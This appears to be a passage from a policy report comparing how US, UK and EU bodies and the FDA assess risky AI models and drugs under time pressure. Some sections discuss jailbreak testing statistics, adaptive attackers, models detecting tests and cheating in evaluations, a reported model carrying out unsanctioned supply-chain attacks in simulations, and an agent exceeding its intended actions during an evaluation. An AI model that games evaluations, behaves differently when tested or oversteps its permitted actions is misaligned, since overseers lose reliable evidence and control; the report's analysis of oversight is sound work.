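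The last step is to review the results for errors and cheating, remove dangerous details and hear the developer's objections. Software can flag suspicious runs, but a fair hearing takes people and at least a few days. Review is also the easiest step to skip in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order because the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors.

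V4 Pro's assessment took a week and GLM-5.2's took 31 days, which suggests that the order's 30-day window can be enough for a broad comparison if the tests already exist. Urgent assessments of AI models have no set timetable, unlike drug reviews, which have official deadlines.

### How many attempts it takes to trust a safeguard

Suppose that a safeguard lets through a fraction *p* of harmful requests and that testers make *n* independent attempts. The chance that it blocks every one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, testers can set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

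(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 attempts without a failure, this bound is 1 percent, which supports the claim that the safeguard blocks at least 99 percent of such requests. To support 99.9 percent, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed for 99 percent from 300 to roughly 470.

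CAISI's private test of cyber safeguards contains 30 malicious requests. A model that refused all 30 could still have a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. To support Anthropic's claim that its new Fable 5 classifier was over 99 percent effective, a test would need about 300 attempts, all of them blocked.

Software can send 300 requests in an afternoon, so time is rarely the obstacle. Making the requests independent and representative is harder. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single attempt than to 300, because a filter that blocks the first will probably block the rest. The bound also applies only to the kind of request the testers sampled.

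### Attackers who adapt

If a safeguard blocks 99.5 percent of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through at least once. Skilled attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse or share it, and the safeguard's average failure rate no longer describes their chances.

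All 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 failed, but the center also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model and refine them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds than other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. Testers using only the public attacks would have missed that difference.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has some protection against persistent attackers, because it can notice and close an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests. A jailbreak that takes 1,000 attempts to find is therefore less dangerous in a hosted model than in a downloaded one. Assessors should also check whether the developer's monitoring would have noticed the attempts, which takes longer than counting blocked requests.

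### When nobody finds a universal jailbreak

A short search that finds no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose one exists, and a team that would need 200 hours on average to find it has 40. If discoveries come at a constant rate, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−40/200), or about 18 percent. Someone who was 80 percent sure beforehand that the model had such a jailbreak should still be about 77 percent sure after the search fails.

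With 1,000 hours, the same calculation would lower that belief to about 3 percent. But it assumes that all searchers are equally good, and the Fable 5 case shows that this is unsafe. UK AISI made progress in a short first round where outside bug hunters had failed in more than 1,000 hours. The number of hours means little unless testers also report who searched, what access they had and how close they came.

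### Models that recognise a test

Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test might refuse a request it would carry out for a customer, or perform worse at a dangerous task than it can. Testers then have to guess how it would behave if it had not detected the test.

Extra attempts do not solve this, because the same error can affect every attempt. If a model recognises all 300 harmful requests as a test and refuses them, the calculated upper bound of 1 percent on its rate of compliance is correct for tests but may be far too low for ordinary use.

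The ready-made benchmarks that make a quick assessment possible may also be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. Few real companies have a network with no defenders and a complete route for an intruder. Testers can build more convincing settings and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but both take time, and a model may not reveal its suspicion.

Test awareness casts much less doubt on a successful attack than on a reassuring result, because a working exploit works whether or not the model suspected a test. In a deployment dispute, test awareness therefore weakens the developer's evidence more than the government's.

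### What a week can settle

A well-prepared team with good access could probably answer several of the questions in a dispute like the one over Fable 5 within a week, though usually only in part:

| Question | What the team could establish | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reported bypass work? | Yes or no, with a success rate | Whether other bypasses exist |
| Does it unlock abilities that weaker models lack? | Success rates for several models on the same hard tasks | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
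| Is the model better at cyberattacks than its rivals? | A rough ranking, as with Kimi K3 | Its performance against defended networks |
| Does the developer's fix work? | Whether it stops the reported technique | How long it would hold against attackers who adapt |
| Does a universal jailbreak exist? | Yes, if the team finds one | Everything else, if it does not |
| Does the model behave the same outside tests? | Very little | Most of the question |

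More time would not be enough to assess some dangers, because evaluators do not agree on how to measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists loss of control over a model and a model's ability to improve itself as examples, and argues that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. If a government and a developer have not agreed on a method before a dispute, either can reject an unwelcome result by objecting to the method used.

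## Britain's institute without powers and the EU office with them

CAISI can't give orders and, since June 2026, has published no reports on American models in their own right. UK AISI has no powers either, but it publishes findings, including some that are awkward for the companies it depends on. The EU AI Office has the powers both lack. The British and EU designs each avoid part of what went wrong in Washington, but each has a problem of its own.

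### What UK AISI finds and publishes

Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Bloomberg describes UK AISI, which has £66 million a year, as the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading models. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's total backing at £360 million.

The institute released its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model six days after the company announced it. It could publish that quickly because it had early access to the model, which no other body outside the United States had, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The testing may therefore have taken longer than six days.

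Developers have acted on the institute's findings. NIST reported that in September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements from joint research by UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI said both companies had given it in-depth access for this work, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other programs rely on.) The institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the company's next models, so this is good evidence that dependence on companies has not deterred it from publishing unfavourable findings. But OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 25 days earlier, so the result came too late to affect the launch.

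UK AISI has also published a failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, an AI agent with internet access did things the testers had not intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated and released the results, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by AI minister Kanishka Narayan. He added that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer in a dispute could reasonably cite that as a reason not to give the institute an unreleased model. On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

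It is harder to find a case in which UK AISI published something that its own government did not want. In a letter of 30 November, its directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain", and that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day while calling for a G20 agreement on AI, The Straits Times reported. The warning supported his policy, so it can't show how he would treat one that did not.

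Outsiders also have trouble finding out what the institute has tested but not disclosed. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Members of Parliament have also struggled to question the testers. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members would be away. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work".

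### The change of name and remit in 2025

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle took bias and freedom of speech off its agenda and listed what remained: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the name change to Britain's refusal that week to sign an international pact on inclusive and ethical AI.

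The new remit also brought the institute closer to the security services. The UK government announced that the institute would work with the national security community and build on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's research laboratory. It saw a shift of attention towards military and intelligence uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

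The AI Security Institute's narrower remit probably helps in disputes like those of 2026, which centered on hacking, because the institute has concentrated on that subject. The remit would be a handicap in a dispute over a model that discriminates or slants political information. However, the institute has not narrowed its work completely, since its website still gives prominence to large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people.

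### How the institute lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's summary of that report, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only Washington would end up reviewing the leading models.

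A likely reason came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them.

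That is a reasonable aim, since a model that finds software flaws is safest if few people can use it until the flaws are fixed. But the official also said the request followed US policy for "every new frontier model". In June, UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. Either American testers had gone first then too, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

Anthropic seems to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to expand access at home and abroad. It then released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but Stan, in describing the Politico story, names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

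OpenAI's response is less clear. It declined to comment, and nobody seems to have established whether it withheld Sol and Luna. Astra's system card shows that OpenAI had let UK AISI test that model at some stage.

The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the administration. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for this, confirmed it the next day, about six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1.

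Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The White House had interrupted the access without using any legal power, and Britain had no legal power to restore it. Washington would have the most reason to repeat the request during a dispute with an American developer, which is also when an outside referee would be most useful.

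### Whether Britain will give the institute powers

British ministers have turned down the idea of legal powers for the institute several times, usually with the same argument:

- In July 2025 an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators were best placed to supervise most AI systems at the point of use.
- In October 2025 a question in the House of Lords concerned "binding regulatory functions". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research.
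- In April 2026 an MP asked about compulsory independent assessments of AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. The institute's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

The strongest challenge came on 16 June 2026, four days after the Fable 5 shutdown, when a member of the Lords pointed out that UK AISI had found ways around the model's safeguards before launch and Anthropic had released it anyway. The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the exchange, in which the minister again defended existing regulators and did not address the proposed power.

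When peers discussed AI legislation again in July, one noted that the institute still couldn't compel companies. The minister pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

There seems to be no published plan to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. Burnham's principles for the G20 agreement include independent verification of AI development. This could eventually give the institute or a similar body a formal role, but it is unclear who would do the verifying.

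Until then, ministers can reshape the institute as they like. In September 2026, Burnham, Narayan and the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's best-known official, would become its Vice-Chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Ministers have used their control more gently than the White House has with CAISI, but no British law would stop them from removing a director after four days.

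### The EU procedure, step by step

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a procedure that neither Washington nor London has. The AI Office carries it out on the Commission's behalf:

| Step | What happens | What protects the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientists warns that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level | The panel must give reasons, and the Commission need not act |
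| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission demands technical documents and other records | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission tests the model or appoints independent experts to do it | Published rules cover access and the choice of experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission asks the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The developer can offer commitments that end the case |
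| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission can fine the developer | The developer can see the file and answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's top court can review the fine |

The Commission does not have to take every step in order. For example, an alert from the scientists can lead straight to an evaluation. Articles 91 and 93 use the word "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

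WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says withdrawal is for "serious cases", but Article 93 sets no such condition. Binding commitments would resemble the promises from Anthropic that ended the Fable 5 dispute, except that the Commission would have to record them in a formal decision.

An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the details of evaluations. It covers the technical means developers must use to give access, the selection of outside experts and the protection of confidential information, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the consultation draft, the Commission could ask to see items including programming interfaces, source code, model weights and infrastructure. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*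 reports that the draft also set criteria for the experts' independence and required an open selection procedure.

These protections sensibly guard against the Commission picking friendly experts, but they could be slow. An open competition is a poor way to find testers in the week after someone reports a jailbreak, so the AI Office would need to choose its experts before a crisis. The draft did provide for interim measures in urgent cases, as part of proceedings that may lead to a fine.

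A developer's right to be heard also weakens in an emergency. The market surveillance rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Anthropic had no such right in June, when Commerce restricted its models without setting a date for a review.

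### What the EU courts can review

The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under the Act and may cancel, reduce or increase them, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The judges can therefore set the fine they think is right, even if the Commission disagrees. American courts have no comparable power over export controls.

The clause covers only fines. A developer contesting a demand to withdraw a model would have to bring an ordinary action, in which judges review whether the Commission acted lawfully and tend to give it some latitude on complex technical questions. Such cases usually take more than a year. A judge can suspend the decision in the meantime, but only if the developer shows urgency and a plausible case. The ruling on suspension might matter more than the final judgment if the developer expects to replace the model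 within months.

### What has applied since August 2026

The rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). When Fable 5 went offline in June, the AI Office could have talked to Anthropic but not compelled it to do anything.

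The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act shortly before that date. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems (until August 2028 for those built into regulated products) and banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It did not delay the enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 101* keeps the maximum fine at 3 percent of turnover.

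The Commission does not appear to have announced any formal use of these powers. It said that its informal talks with developers would continue after 2 August and, "if anything, intensify" (European Commission's guidance on enforcement). A developer may already have changed a model because of these talks, but the public would have no way of knowing.

Reluctance to confront AI companies is probably not the whole explanation. In January 2026 the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to open a formal investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool. The AI Act's powers were only four months old in early December, and a formal case takes time to prepare.

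### Powers and trust

UK AISI has less reason than the AI Office to distort a finding, because its findings don't automatically trigger any action. In June it could tell Anthropic that its testers were making progress towards a universal jailbreak without having to decide whether Fable 5 should launch. With a veto, it would have had to block a major American product or explain why it had not. Ministers, Anthropic and the White House would all have had a motive to pressure the testers.

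The drawback is that people with a stake in the result can withhold the model instead of disputing the finding. UK AISI lost early access in September even though it had done nothing wrong.

The institute also showed little interest in arbitrating. In the Lords debate of 16 June, a peer asked whether Britain had checked that Anthropic was fixing the jailbreak and whether Washington would then lift its controls. The minister spoke of the institute's "great relationships" with developers and declined to discuss American export decisions. The institute had tested both models, so it was better placed than almost anyone outside the US government to comment on the evidence. But any opinion would have offended either the company or the government on which its access depended.

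The AI Office can fine a developer that refuses access, so a request from the White House would not be enough to keep it out. But the Act applies only to models that developers place on the EU market, and Mythos 5.1, which was at first available only to American organisations, probably fell outside it. That September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. The EU's most advanced access to Anthropic's cyber models therefore seems to have come through goodwill too.

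Legal access may also produce less information than voluntary access. A company has to answer a formal request, but the AI Office has to know what to ask. In their joint work with UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic explained unpublished features of their safeguards because they wanted the institute to find weaknesses. If they faced a possible fine, their lawyers would probably advise them to disclose less.

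The larger difficulty is that the Commission judges its own decisions. If it asked a developer to withdraw a model and a later evaluation showed that the risk was trivial, colleagues of the officials who had asked for the withdrawal would have to accept that result. Access to the file, published procedures and the courts make such a result harder to hide, but they work best after the decision has been made.

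UK AISI is probably the more credible source on the facts in an urgent dispute over a model it has already tested, at least when the British government has no stake in the outcome. The AI Office would be more useful against a developer that refuses to let anyone examine its model. The office's credibility will be hard to judge until the Commission publishes an evaluation that goes against its own position.

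## Drug regulation: emergency authorization and overruled scientists

Unlike AI testing bodies so far, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a long public record of findings that its own government did not want. It also has more power than any of those bodies. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the agency can restrict the drug afterwards.

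### Who decides at the FDA

The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and a decision about a drug can involve three levels of officials. Career scientists, including doctors, statisticians and chemists, examine the company's data and write reviews. The commissioner runs the agency. The president appoints the commissioner with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at any time. The health secretary can overrule both the scientists and the commissioner.

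Most decisions are made at the first level. The director of a drug office signs the approval after consulting the review team, and political appointees almost never take part, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026). But this is a custom. Margaret Hamburg, commissioner from 2009 to 2015, said in an interview that Congress had given the secretary "the actual authority for decision-making in these matters", as reported by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

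FDA reviewers therefore have little more formal protection than CAISI's testers, who also work for a secretary who can ignore them. The difference is in procedure. FDA staff apply a legal standard set by Congress, which requires a company to show that its drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. After an approval, the agency publishes the staff's reviews, including their disagreements.

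For difficult cases, the FDA can also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote. The vote does not bind the agency. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of its 11 advisers had voted to accept the main trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Three of them resigned. The committee did not stop a doubtful approval, but its advice was public.

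### Emergency contraception, 2011 to 2013

In February 2011 the drugmaker Teva asked the FDA to let people of any age buy Plan B One-Step, a single-pill emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. At the time, girls of 16 and under needed one, and pharmacists kept the pill behind the counter. On 7 December FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg announced that the agency had been ready to approve the request but that Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius had directed it to refuse. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*, a timeline from the side that later sued, calls the order unprecedented.

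Sebelius gave a scientific reason, saying that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11 and that Teva's studies did not cover every age group that would have been able to buy the pill. President Obama backed her. Hamburg disagreed in public, telling her interviewer that "the science supported the decision to move forward".

Sebelius replaced the scientists' reading of the data with her own, rather than just weighing their finding differently. The law left her little choice if she wanted to refuse. The legal test is whether people can use a drug safely without a doctor, and voters' comfort with the answer is not part of it, so a political objection had to be made in scientific terms.

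Women's health campaigners had petitioned the FDA for the same change, and the agency rejected the petition five days after Sebelius's order. The campaigners challenged the refusal in a federal court in New York. On 5 April 2013 Judge Edward Korman struck down the restrictions as "arbitrary and capricious" and called the secretary's intervention "politically motivated", according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013).

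Under that test, a judge asks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation for its decision, but does not repeat the scientific work. Korman could do this because he could compare the scientists' conclusion with the secretary's reasons for rejecting it.

After the ruling, the FDA first approved the pill for buyers aged 15 and over, and the government appealed. Gaffney (2013) reports in *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal, Claims Agency Actions Undermining Public Confidence* that on 10 May Korman accused the agency of a "filibuster through the appellate process". Hamburg was a defendant, so her agency was fighting a judgment that agreed with its own scientists. The government then gave up its appeal, and on 20 June the FDA approved the pill without an age limit, more than 18 months after Sebelius had stopped it.

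Anthropic could not have used this route in June 2026, because the law exempts export controls from such review. Even without the exemption, 18 months is longer than most AI models stay on the market. The first day of the Plan B case is more useful for AI. Hamburg announced her staff's findings as the secretary overruled them, so nobody could later claim that the scientists had agreed with the secretary.

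### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorization for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs that President Trump had repeatedly promoted as treatments for COVID-19. Such an authorization lets doctors use a product in a crisis before the FDA has approved it for that purpose. This one covered supplies from the national stockpile, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mostly laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients.

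Emergency authorization has a much lower standard than approval. The FDA needs only to find that it is "reasonable to believe" a product may be effective, according to JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020), and that the product's likely benefits outweigh its risks. In March 2020 almost any drug with a promising laboratory result could have met the first requirement. It is hard to tell how much political pressure affected the decision, because a reviewer might have said yes out of either honest judgment or fear.

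The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops and buys emergency medicines for the health department, requested the authorization. Its director, Rick Bright, later said in a whistleblower complaint that political leaders had pressed for much wider access to the drugs and that he had accepted the authorization as the more limited option. He also objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had never inspected. The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the drugs, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). The department moved Bright to another agency in April, and in June he was still trying to get his old job back.

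The answer came from RECOVERY, a large British trial that randomly assigned patients to hydroxychloroquine or ordinary care. On 5 June its investigators announced that 25.7 percent of the 1,542 patients on the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of the 3,132 receiving ordinary care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results ruled out a large benefit. Ten days later the FDA revoked the authorization, 79 days after granting it. The agency said the drugs were unlikely to work against COVID-19 and that their risks, including heart problems, outweighed any benefit.

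BARDA, by then under a new acting director, had asked for the revocation. The FDA's revocation letter (FDA, 2020) is dated 15 June, the same day as BARDA's request, so officials had presumably settled the matter beforehand. *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (The Nation Thailand, 2020) describes the revocation as reversing a decision that had been harshly criticized for putting politics ahead of science.

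The unwelcome finding prevailed within three months, but only after researchers outside the US government had produced it. The law helped, because an emergency authorization depends on conditions that the FDA can reassess as evidence arrives. The controls on Fable 5 had no comparable conditions. They rested partly on a finding of "unacceptable risk". Like "may be effective", that standard is so vague that an official under pressure can meet it with very little evidence, because any highly capable AI model *may* help an attacker.

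### Fixing the vaccine standard in public

By the summer of 2020 the FDA had reason to expect similar pressure over vaccines. Trump wanted a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, and in August he accused "the deep state, or whoever" at the FDA of trying to delay the results until after the vote.

The agency had already published part of its standard in June, before any company had results from a large trial:

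- The vaccine had to reduce cases of COVID-19 by at least 50 percent.
- The lower end of the statistical range around that estimate had to be above 30 percent, so that a lucky result in a small trial would not pass.

In the autumn the FDA added a rule for emergency authorization. Half of the people in a trial had to be at least two months past their final dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Given when the trials had started, the rule made an authorization before the election almost impossible. Trump said on 23 September that the White House "may or may not approve" the new guidance, which it then delayed for about two weeks.

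FDA officials found another way to publish the two-month rule. The agency's vaccine advisers were to meet on 22 October, and the FDA routinely posts briefing papers before their meetings. On 6 October it included the rule in those papers. The White House cleared the formal guidance the same day, and Trump called the rules a "political hit job".

Nine drug companies, including Pfizer, had meanwhile promised not to seek authorization until their vaccines met the FDA's requirements. They had reason to defend a rule that delayed their own products, because a vaccine that the public distrusted would have been worth little to them. For the same reason, a leading AI developer might prefer a demanding public standard to a private arrangement with officials.

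The episode is the best example here of a standard set before the results were known. In October neither the FDA nor the White House knew how well the vaccines worked. If the agency had announced the two-month rule after Pfizer reported its results, the rule would have looked like a way to delay one particular vaccine and would have been easy to waive. CAISI has no published pass mark, and it has no routine document like the FDA's briefing papers in which it could publish one against the White House's wishes.

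### Why three weeks were enough

Pfizer applied for authorization of its vaccine on 20 November. The FDA published its staff's analysis on 8 December, and two days later the advisory committee voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, after a full day of public discussion. The agency authorized the vaccine on 11 December, 21 days after the application. That day, The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff had told Commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorize the vaccine by evening or resign. Hahn disputed the account. Even if the account was true, the threat probably brought the decision forward by no more than a day, because the advisers had already voted and the staff's analysis was already public.

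Three weeks were enough because the slow part was over. About 43,000 people had joined Pfizer's trial, which began its main stage in July, and neither they nor their doctors knew who had received the vaccine. Among people with no sign of earlier infection, 170 caught COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose. Eight of them had received the vaccine and 162 a placebo. As the two groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly

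1 − 8/162 ≈ 95 percent.

The vaccine's efficacy was so far above the 50 percent standard that small errors in the data could not have changed the conclusion. FDA reviewers spent the three weeks checking individual records, repeating Pfizer's calculations and examining how the company made the vaccine. Pfizer had already been sending material on the vaccine for months.

The review could support only a limited claim. Nearly 22,000 people in the trial had received the vaccine. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests of AI safeguards, a side effect that occurred in none of them could still affect up to about one person in 7,000. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause, mostly in young men, was identified as a side effect in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines. In December 2020, the FDA authorized the vaccine only for emergency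 use. It gave full approval in August 2021, about three months after Pfizer completed its application for that approval.

To decide as quickly, an AI testing body would need to have most of its evidence before the dispute began:

| What the FDA had before Pfizer applied | What an AI testing body would need |
|---|---|
| A published standard for efficacy and follow-up | A published rule on how much help to attackers, or how high a safeguard failure rate, justifies a restriction |
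| A large trial that followed a written plan | The developer's test results, from a plan that the testers had seen before the tests |
| Access to individual patient records | Access to full test transcripts, the model and its safeguards |
| A placebo group | Results for other available models on the same tasks |
| Advisers with a meeting date and checks for conflicts of interest | A standing panel with security clearances, on call at a few days' notice |

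Anthropic had some of this when Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5, but the testers had not followed a plan that the government accepted in advance, and the results for other models came from Anthropic after the shutdown. Both models were restored in less than three weeks, so time alone does not explain why the public still has no finding on the disputed point.

Pfizer submitted the same vaccine it had tested, but an AI developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, and each change makes earlier test results a little less relevant. Attackers also adapt faster than a virus does. Even a well-prepared AI tester would therefore have to repeat part of its evaluation during the dispute, particularly the attempts to get past the current safeguards.

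Strict standards can also cause deaths if they delay something useful. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 when the FDA authorized the vaccine. The two-month rule probably delayed authorization by a few weeks at most, since Pfizer announced its first results only on 9 November, and few doses were available at first. But an AI testing body that insisted on complete evidence before allowing a withdrawn model back into use could do similar harm if hospitals or network defenders relied on that model.

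### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA normally takes much longer than three weeks, but it works to deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide on most applications within a set time. The original target was 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority ones.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether these deadlines led to rushed approvals. They first examined when the FDA approved new drugs between 1950 and 2005, and found that under the new system decisions piled up in the last weeks before a deadline. They then took drugs that companies had submitted since January 1993 and compared those approved in the two months before their deadline with those approved at any other time:

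| Later event | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. For example, if 2 percent of drugs approved at other times later had to be withdrawn, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of drugs approved close to the deadline had to be withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because few drugs had such problems, and the true ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to nearly 28.

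The drugs approved near a deadline included some famous failures such as the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter described the deadlines as a proxy for pressure to approve drugs, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, answered that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always reject one.

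The FDA also found errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published revised numbers, but said that the FDA's records contained errors too and that his conclusions stood. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, or about 13, later had severe safety problems.

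*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 reply, so they were defending their agency's record, although that does not make their objections wrong.

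Confounding is a serious problem here. A drug with puzzling data takes longer to review and is more likely to reach the deadline undecided, and it may also be more dangerous. If so, it would have had more safety problems even with unlimited review time. The evidence that decisions pile up around the deadline is much stronger than the evidence that this affects safety.

The 30-day window in the US review of new AI models could cause a similar pile-up. If a developer plans to launch on day 31, testers who are still unsure on day 29 will feel the pressure that Carpenter described. They need an acceptable third answer besides "safe" and "dangerous". FDA reviewers can refuse an application and list the missing evidence, and a drug does not go on sale just because they miss a deadline. The order that created the AI review has no such rules.

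### One-month reviews and political pressure since 2025

In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary began offering "national priority vouchers", which promised some companies a decision in one or two months on drugs that served national interests. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) notes that companies could previously expect to wait six to ten months, and that agency staff, industry and public health experts worried about the speed and the potential for political interference.

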